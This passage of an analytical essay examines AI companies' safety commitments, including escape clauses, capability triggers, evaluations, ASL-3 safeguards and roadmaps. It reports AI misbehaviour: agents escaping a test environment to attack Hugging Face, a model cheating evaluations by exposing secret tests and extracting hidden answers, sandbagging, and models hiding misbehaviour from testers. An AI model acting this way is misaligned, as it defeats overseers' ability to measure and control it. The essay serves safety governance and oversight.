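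Calvin's list also included a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company believes this, its promise to delay will rarely require it to give up much, since the promise lapses as soon as it loses the lead. Mowshowitz later noticed a tension in Amodei's own account, pointing out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example to its industry from second place, or from joint first. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by falling behind than the case for version 3 implies.

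### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had written its own escape clause ten months earlier, in its April 2025 framework. If another developer releases or develops a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two thresholds) without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back up that last claim. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

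OpenAI's version sets a stricter burden of proof than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's full requirements stand until it has confirmed something about a rival. But the conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a rival with no safeguards. As rivals make the world more dangerous, OpenAI can also more easily judge that the overall risk hasn't risen, because its own contribution looks smaller beside theirs.

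When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's reckless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the escape clause or announcing anything. To judge this commitment from outside, a reader would need to see how much weight the group gave to that baseline risk.

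Both companies now ask for rules that would make such clauses unnecessary. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI paused some of its work in September 2026 and has since called for shared thresholds that every leading developer would have to meet before going further, so that cautious developers don't lose business, the news outlet RBC-Ukraine reported.

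### Rules that might already have stopped the work

One writer has responded to these revisions by proposing "retroactive" if-then commitments. AI companies, he argues, should now do whatever their rules would have required had they written them several years ago. Someone writing such a rule in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them. He concludes that the companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on what protections are needed, and resume only once those protections are in place. Even a doubtful case should trigger the pause, because the rule is meant to catch systems that look dangerous before there is proof that they are.

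The claim that a trigger written in 2020 would have fired is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable systems. Few people writing a tripwire in 2020 would have required anything more serious. Acting on doubtful evidence also has precedent, since the leading companies did so when they strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. But they already had safeguards to strengthen, whereas the retroactive rule requires a pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be enough.

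The other columns are weaker evidence, because anyone choosing a trigger today for 2020 already knows what happened and is bound to pick one that fires. A fairer test is a trigger that was actually written early, such as the one Anthropic wrote in 2023 for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that it had set the bar too low, since a model at that level wouldn't need the stricter safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. This might mean that early triggers are poor guesses, as Karnofsky warned in 2024, or that companies drop triggers they don't like. We can't tell which from this episode, because Anthropic was judging its own rule.

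The owner cell is blank because nobody in 2020 had the authority to bind companies that in some cases didn't exist yet. The exit condition depends on "AI safety researchers" agreeing, but no body exists to declare that they have. They agree on little about timing. Karnofsky's critic, who also criticises the AI companies, said he would ideally halt progress at roughly the capabilities he expects in early 2027. He favours stopping as soon as possible only because the world is far from able to arrange a halt by then.

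A more modest version would survive these objections. Whenever a company replaced a trigger, it could keep testing new models against the old one and publish the results, along with its reasons for no longer acting on the old trigger. The company could still correct a bad rule, and outsiders could see how often the change had let it continue when the old rule would have required it to stop.

### Anthropic's planned rule on pace

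In a roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be supplemented by rules on the pace of research. It set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing a framework on pace and promised to explain itself if it decided not to publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Roadmap goals don't bind the company, but it keeps a public record of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it finished one, an automated method for finding ways round its filters, almost three months before the target date. That goal was an engineering task, whereas a rule on pace would require Anthropic to give something up, and it has less of a record on goals of that kind.

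Amodei announced a first instalment on 30 November, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay setting out the plan, he wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

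In the decision-point table, the waiting period has a clear trigger and needs no difficult test, so almost any employee could tell whether the company had kept to it. But its exit condition is a date, so nobody has to show anything on the fifteenth day, and waiting does not make a dangerous model safer. The training delay has a more useful exit condition, progress on safety and security, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has been met. Anthropic also makes that decision under new pressure, because it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November.

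Still, the delay counts in favour of Karnofsky's side. Anthropic held back training and paused general releases of new frontier models under a policy that critics had described as abandoning restraint. But OpenAI was also pausing work that year, and governments were paying much closer attention, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the policy.

The same month, METR, which Anthropic had agreed in October to let assess its models and safety practices, reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This bears directly on the promise to delay. Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model is also a doubling, but from a different baseline. In July, Anthropic had revised the threshold to make clear that AI progress has to run at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The threshold isn't met if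 AI doubles the speed of research while other things slow it down, so that overall progress looks normal. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The threshold is defensible. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any changes to it and also decide whether a model has crossed it.

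## How the trigger is observed

Decision owners can act only on the evidence others bring them. In the river-crossing plan, a patrol can simply check the ridge for guns. Nobody can tell by looking at an AI model whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and letting a novice try would be unsafe. Companies therefore watch for something they expect to accompany that capability, such as a high score on questions about laboratory work. A commitment's value depends heavily on how well this substitute indicates the dangerous capability and how soon the result reaches the decision owner.

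### Filling in the trigger, observer and timing columns

A staff that treats a trigger as a critical information requirement needs to write down which indicator stands for the trigger, who collects it, how often, and how long the result takes to reach the owner. It also helps to record when the result will be out of date. The patrol's report is half an hour old when the column reaches the crossroads, and guns can move in that time. A test result also ages, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its release.

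OpenAI's framework of April 2025 gives enough detail to try this on its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry:

| Cell | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Stated |
| Indicator | Automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance | Stated, but without the scores |
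| Observer | OpenAI's staff; outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available | Stated |
| Frequency | Before each release the framework covers, and sometimes at a checkpoint during development | Stated |
| Time to reach the owner | The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation goes to Leadership | Blank: no deadline |
| Goes stale | When a change in how people can use the model makes the old report inapplicable | Implied |

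OpenAI promises safeguards for its higher "Critical" threshold while a model is still in development, but it normally runs the tests before release, which may be too late. It will test at an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. An early test therefore depends on OpenAI predicting the danger, and a surprising jump in capability could go unnoticed until the model was nearly finished.

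### From a capability to a judgement

Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle the biology question. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the model, and tell them to produce and release a weapon. A second group would try the same without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so the nearest substitute is his limit eval, in which the model guides an amateur through a harmless task of similar difficulty. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use cheaper proxies, which measure something a model would need to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that can't explain why a laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to be able to help a beginner complete it.

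As with other easy tests, a model's failure on a proxy is better evidence than a pass. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, calls reasoning from failed tests an "inability argument". He says that making the argument properly means giving the model harder and harder tasks until it fails some, then claiming that those failures show an upper limit on what it can do. He warned that companies' reports can easily end up describing only what the companies happened to try, which doesn't establish a limit.

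At OpenAI, staff turn the threshold into proxy tests and choose an "indicative" score for each before writing their report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. If every test result is below its indicative score, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

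Test scores can be too low or too high. They can be too low because the testers haven't found the best way to use the model. To reduce this error, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI says it would then use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability. Scores can be too high because a model with web access may find the answers online and score well without the skill being tested. When OpenAI cleaned up one of its biology tests in 2025, the score of an earlier model, o3, fell from 43 per cent.

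The low scores are the more serious problem for a safety rule. To say that a model can't do something, a company needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but testing gives only a lower limit. The company has to cover the gap with a margin of safety, by setting the rule-out score well below the level that would worry it.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

By early 2025, testers were running out of tasks that models failed. METR had designed a set of AI research tasks to take a skilled person eight hours, and Painter said models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected inability arguments to become harder to make for almost every kind of threat.

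Biology was the first category in which OpenAI treated a model as High. In April 2025, the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the models o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold in every category. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

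The test results show why it was hard to say:

- On 350 virology questions that OpenAI had kept out of training, the new model did no better than its predecessors. But all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 per cent.
- On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, the new model scored highest, yet every model fell short of the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
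- On questions about practical know-how that rarely appears in print, every model beat the 63 per cent scored by a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the new model got four right, where o3 had averaged 1.5.

A company that had promised to act only if a model beat the experts on laboratory procedures would not have acted, while one that had chosen the virology questions would have acted more than a year earlier, when GPT-4o came out. Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and that its mistakes could delay even semi-experienced users by months.

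OpenAI said it made this decision because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking important. This is sensible, since a test that compares each model only with the last would miss this kind of gradual change. Three weeks later, OpenAI used almost the same words when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

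Anthropic and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards on similar grounds that year. All these decisions rested on early warnings, which outsiders sometimes mistook for findings. Fortune (2025) reported that the High rating meant ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful assistance, which OpenAI said it hadn't established. The trigger cell should therefore distinguish "treated as met" from "found to be met". OpenAI has since moved from the first to the second in hacking. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical, and by September it believed that it was.

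The case for acting on a warning is that a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger. If OpenAI put filters on a harmless model, some biologists would get unhelpful answers and the company would waste some money. If it left them off a dangerous one, people might die. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for classifying the model before it had definitive evidence. This reasoning is harder to follow when the response is to halt development, because a false alarm could lose the company its place in the market. Companies will probably ask for much better evidence at the thresholds where stopping is the only option.

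"Cannot rule out" also gives the tester a lot of discretion. A company that wants to avoid the trigger can choose a test that is difficult for reasons unrelated to the danger, then declare the capability absent when the model fails. Publishing the rule-out scores before testing would make this harder. The outside review that Painter wants, by researchers with the technical skill to check whether each proxy represents the threshold, would also make it harder. He points out that without such reviewers, a company can publish long evaluations that nobody examines.

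### Watching novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to Karnofsky's ideal experiment. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and tried to complete tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely.

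The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the web, but with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The judges didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people did so with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range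 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This result is not a rule-out. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the web group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds. Karnofsky's trigger was a chance of success above 10 per cent. With four successes in 77, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 per cent, which includes his figure. The comparison is rough because his novice had six months and $50,000 and was making a weapon, while the trial spared participants from having to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

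The trial also came late. OpenAI made its decision about ChatGPT agent three weeks after the first session. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August, during the trial, and the AI group got access to both with a couple of weeks or less to go. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Companies may have heard something sooner, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

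A trial this slow can't serve as the indicator for a particular model, but it can show how far to trust the quicker tests. In the summer of 2025, models were beating the average human on virology questions, yet beginners with access to those models did little better at lab work than beginners without it. This suggests that question-and-answer tests overstated how much the models could help novices at the time. A company could run a trial like this every year or so and use the results to adjust the scores at which its faster tests raise an alarm.

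### When the model cheats on the test

METR's measure of software ability is much quicker. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Companies care about this number because a model that can do long stretches of software work unaided is closer to doing AI research.

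In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests its work would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

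| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement and its tasks unreliable at lengths near 270 hours.

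Counting cheats as failures makes sense if the aim is to credit only honest work. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low, which is the kind of error a safety rule must guard against. Counting cheats as successes may credit the model with skills it lacks. Leaving them out seems fairest, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

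METR had to rely instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and therefore didn't think the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well be right, but an argument from the trend assumes that the model follows it, and a tripwire is meant to catch a model that exceeds it.

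Military planners would class a model's ability as information about their own side, like fuel levels, but a model, unlike fuel, can interfere with its own measurement. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had found and reported incidents inside the company. It would be more worried if a later model appeared to behave much better, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. Checking for that would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which a tester brought in before release doesn't have.

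METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under this arrangement, the company learns the result promptly, but the public learns it only with the company's permission.

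### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a sustained doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. Unlike a proxy test, it doesn't require anyone to guess which tasks add up to research. A large enough contribution from AI systems should show up in the pace of progress, whatever tasks they do.

Painter gives a good reason to watch this threshold especially closely, which is that a company must rule it out before it can rule out any other. If AI systems are improving AI systems, nobody can put a firm limit on the speed of progress, so a company can no longer justify saying that its next model won't be able to help with weapons or hacking.

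But an indicator based on results arrives late, and requiring the results to be "sustained" delays it further. OpenAI's framework has a similar measure, which it calls a lagging indicator. The threshold is met if the company can make a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If "several months" means three, the company would have advanced about three generations by the time it confirmed that the threshold had been met. The required response is to halt development until suitable safeguards exist, so the halt would come after most of the change it was supposed to prevent.

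OpenAI pairs this with a leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". That could give earlier warning, but someone has to decide what counts as superhuman, which brings back the problem of choosing tests. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research has the same two parts. Anthropic relies on the pace alone, so it would benefit from an early sign of its own, such as the share of experiments that run without a researcher's help. Painter suggested in 2025 that companies might have to base triggers on usage records and incident reports once task-based tests stopped being informative.

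Choosing the baseline also takes judgement. Anthropic has to pick a past period in which AI gave little help, decide how to measure progress in it, and compare that with the present. If researchers use AI for nearly everything, no recent period will qualify, and each year the comparison has to reach further back, to models less like the current ones. Outside estimates, such as METR's, can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line unless they use the same baseline. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure (RBC-Ukraine). For now, Anthropic chooses the baseline, measures its own progress and announces the result, even though it would have to slow its work if the line were crossed.

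### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

A trigger can also fail because nobody is looking when the model crosses it. The length of tasks that models can complete has been growing roughly exponentially. Bengio and colleagues say that the tasks AI agents could do reliably went from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year, which means a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less. Estimates made later in 2026 are nearer to four months.

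If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of four months:

- tests three months apart allow growth of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7 times, between readings;
- tests six months apart allow growth of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are also three to six months apart. If a model falls just short of the trigger in one test, its successor could be nearly three times as capable on this measure before anyone checks again.

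Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 40-hour tasks half the time. It has to set the alarm below 40 hours, at about 14 hours if it tests every six months or about 24 if it tests every three months. If running the tests, writing the report and reaching a decision takes another month, the alarm has to go down to about 12 or 20 hours, respectively.

The floor-and-ceiling problem lowers both figures further. If determined users could eventually get the model to do tasks twice as long as the testers managed, the figures halve again, to about 6 and 10 hours. A company that hasn't built its safeguards also has to allow for the months that will take. Six months of building would lower the alarm in the twice-yearly case to about 2 hours, so low that the company would be better off starting the work immediately.

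The calculation is crude. Software tasks are a poor guide to biology, and models improve in jumps, whenever a company finishes a new one, so the real growth between two tests could be zero or far above the average. The doubling time may also shrink. If it fell from four months to two, which is roughly what a doubled pace of research would mean on this measure, six months would allow eightfold growth instead of 2.8-fold. A margin based on the old rate would then be far too small just as the research threshold was being crossed. Tying tests to the amount of computing used in training, as Anthropic did in 2023, helps because the company then tests sooner when it moves faster.

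But more frequent tests can't make up for a bad measurement. METR's usual scoring put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours with a range of 5 to 40, so the true value could lie on either side of nearly every alarm in this example. The figure that counts cheating as success is more than four and a half doublings higher, or about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. A company in that position would gain little from testing every three months instead of every six. It would do better to spend the money on tests that the model can't cheat and, until it has them, to act on the highest reading it can't rule out.

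## Whether the response and the next step are prepared

When the patrol reports guns on the ridge, the brigade can turn south only because its engineers started laying the trackway at midnight. Similarly, an AI company that learns in time that its model is dangerous needs a response it has already prepared. A company can fill in the branch and exit cells of its table clearly even if the safeguards they describe don't exist.

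### Filling in the branch column

Once the promise is in the cell, five questions help to judge whether the branch is ready:

1. Specified: could an engineer start building the safeguard from the description, and could an outsider tell if part of it were missing?
2. Built: does it exist yet, on the systems that will need it?
3. Resourced: who works on it, and can the company afford to run it for as long as the danger lasts?
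4. Rehearsed: has anybody switched it on, or tried to defeat it, before the company depends on it?
5. In time: is the lead time shorter than the warning?

The lead time is how long the safeguard takes to get ready, and the warning is the time between the alarm and when the company needs the safeguard. In the river example, the patrol's report gives two and a half hours' warning before the column reaches the ford, but the trackway takes five hours to get ready. Starting the engineers at midnight is therefore a separate decision, and it needs its own row in the table, with its own owner and trigger.

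A promise to stop work needs preparation, even though a company can stop without building anything. The company has to be able to afford the stop, and its staff need to know which work it covers and what to do instead.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards it had never used before. Of the responses companies have made to their own triggers, this one looks most like a commander taking a prepared branch.

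The trigger was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had published its plans for the response in October 2024, seven months before the release. It described four layers of protection against misuse: access rules for different kinds of customer, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing holes quickly. It also listed planned security measures, including fake model weights to bait intruders. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, but said that its teams were already building the protections against misuse and that many of the security measures were in place.

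The warning came in February 2025 with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the threshold that ordinary protections were sufficient, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to put the stricter protections on its next top model even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted them running before they were required, and it expected to have to correct the first version.

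That gave Anthropic about three months of warning, and it had been working on the safeguards for at least seven months by the time it used them. Nobody outside the company can tell how fast it could have built them. But if it had waited for the warning before starting work, it might well have had to hold back the release of Claude Opus 4.

The most important safeguard was a set of filters that read what users send and what the model replies, and can block a reply as the model writes it. Anthropic sorted requests into forbidden, sensitive but possibly legitimate, and plainly harmless, generated artificial examples of each, and trained AI models on them to tell the three apart. The filters were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that reliably get round a model's protections. Anthropic reasoned that someone trying to make a weapon needs help over a long period, so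 a trick that works once is much less dangerous than one that works every time. It made no special effort to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the weights, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. One requires two people to authorise access. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that the size of the file slows a theft. If the weights filled two terabytes (an invented figure), a thief copying out a gigabyte every second would finish in just over half an hour. With a limit of ten megabytes a second, the copy would take more than two days, giving the security team more time to notice.

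Anthropic had rehearsed at least the filters. Before the launch, it put them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered rewards through the security company HackerOne to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak. This and other testing turned up a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic says it identified effective fixes. A rehearsal on an older model can't show everything about a new one, but it is much better than finding the same weaknesses after release.

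The branch was less complete than the trigger, however. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but at first the filters covered only biological ones. The limit on outgoing data wasn't in the October plan, and Anthropic described it as preliminary at launch. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard shortly before having to meet it, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Measured against this narrower standard, the safeguards passed the tests for being specified, rehearsed and in time, and mostly passed the test for being built.

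Anthropic acted before it had confirmed that the model met the threshold because its rule at the time didn't require confirmation. The stricter level applied to any model that reached the threshold or that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor on several of the tests, and some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic also found that testing took longer as models got closer to the threshold. Waiting for an answer would have meant either holding back the model or releasing it with weaker protections in the meantime. Instead, Anthropic turned the safeguards on and said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. By February 2026, it was describing its most powerful models as able to give this kind of help.

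This is good evidence that a company can prepare a response early and then use it, but weaker evidence about what companies will do when the response is to stop. The ASL-3 branch added some computing costs and wrongly blocked some questions from legitimate users, but it let Anthropic sell its new model on the day the company chose.

### Responses nobody can build yet

The branch cell is much harder to fill for the most dangerous capabilities. Many companies take their security levels from a RAND report. Its third level is meant to keep out criminal hacking groups, and its higher levels are meant to keep out governments. Painter, whose team at METR advises companies on these documents, said in February 2025 that people in the field disagreed about whether a company could keep out a determined state at all, or only for a limited time. Other responses depend on showing that a company can control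 its model, or that the model shares the company's aims, and he thought this might not be technically possible yet either.

His account suggests several reasons commitments to extreme security are hard to write. A company can't specify a safeguard that nobody has designed, and it has to ask whether it could stay in business while building one. Some companies reach the front of the field with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the proposed requirements might mean stopping all research and moving the whole team to security. Companies seldom ask him to justify the security measures, since they have plenty of expertise themselves. They mainly want to know what their competitors have promised.

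In theory, the commitment still works without a designed safeguard, because the company halts until it has one. But a halt of unknown length is a very different branch from a halt of a few months, and Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own limits because somebody else had. METR's early answer to this was an escape clause, and in Painter's account a company that used it would also press for the state to step in. When an audience member from the UK government asked after his talk what he would want the government to do, Painter said he didn't particularly know and wanted the public and the government to reach their own solution, which left the government's part in the fallback unspecified.

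Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends publishing commitments in this unfinished state. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argues that the realistic alternative is to do very little until the science matures, which could take decades. He suggests that critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often a company revises its document and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

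This is a reasonable test for a vague branch. Where a safeguard is undefined, the table can record the date by which the company says it will define it. But quick revision works best for safeguards that a company can also build quickly. Protection against states may take years to build, so a company that spends two years improving the wording has two fewer years to build it before it is needed.

Some responses that were left undefined have become less demanding as the trigger approached. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons, and said that models crossing it would need stronger protections than ASL-3. The equivalent passage in 2026 covers models that could help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Anthropic now promises protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 for a wider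 range of uses, along with research on the most likely routes to an attack and advice to governments on detecting one early. The newer response is easier to carry out, and Anthropic can probably have it ready in time, but it leaves open whether filters designed to stop novices would stop experts.

Anthropic handled another hard case better. Its older policy required a written argument about the risks from a model pursuing aims of its own once the model crossed a threshold for automating research. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but found this increasingly hard to say with confidence. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. When the safeguard is a written argument, publishing it early serves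 as a rehearsal, because outsiders can point out its weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Under Anthropic's current policy, the response to the most important threshold is a plan of work. GovAI explains that if a model can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists goals, most of them dated, with descriptions and a record of what happened to earlier goals. Anthropic hopes that public dates will push departments that don't normally work together to coordinate, as it believes its policy did for ASL-3. A military planner would read the Roadmap as the preparation schedule for branches that Anthropic hasn't yet taken.

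Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or changed, makes it possible to check the schedule:

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
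| List and cost what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic recorded it as met on 8 July |
| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution, the published principles for its models | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; Anthropic retired the goal |
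| Internal search for jailbreaks that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central, AI-monitored records of critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Wide-ranging improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find ways round its chemical and biological filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme. It gave its automated system the same eight questions that the outside testers had worked on between April and September 2026, against three generations of the filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testers had weeks or months.

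Anthropic designed, ran and graded this test itself, and hasn't yet published the full account it promised. The comparison covered only the biological filters, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. The result is still useful for the rehearsal question, because a company that can attack its own filters in two days can test every new version before release. It also suggests that skilled attackers with capable AI systems could soon search for weaknesses much faster, so the filters will need to improve at the same rate.

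The delayed security project is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to work out by mid-May what its offices and systems would look like under extreme security, with computers cut off from outside networks. It moved the date to September to put people on nearer-term improvements, which it said would do more for safety. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The choice may have been right, but it took effort away from the item with the longest lead time, which is how branches are usually delayed. By October, Anthropic was more hopeful. It had built prototype environments and begun using some of the controls.

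Anthropic came closest to missing the Constitution goal. It tested its arguments about whether its models behave as intended, but less extensively than it had meant to. It also stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its training data because the reviews found nothing that its existing checks hadn't caught. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which goals would work better, and kept only the promise to publish the current Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Anthropic says it tries to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. Outsiders can check that statement in this case only because Anthropic admitted the shortfall when it published the change.

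Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then. But its wide-ranging security improvement, meant to protect its weights from theft, has a target of 1 July 2027, and even then Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its list. If the early date is right, this preparation will take several months longer than the warning allows. Anthropic has also retired the goal that contained regular alignment audits and other measures for upholding the Constitution, but it left unchanged a passage that lists them among the things it expects to have in place.

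### Filling in the exit-condition column

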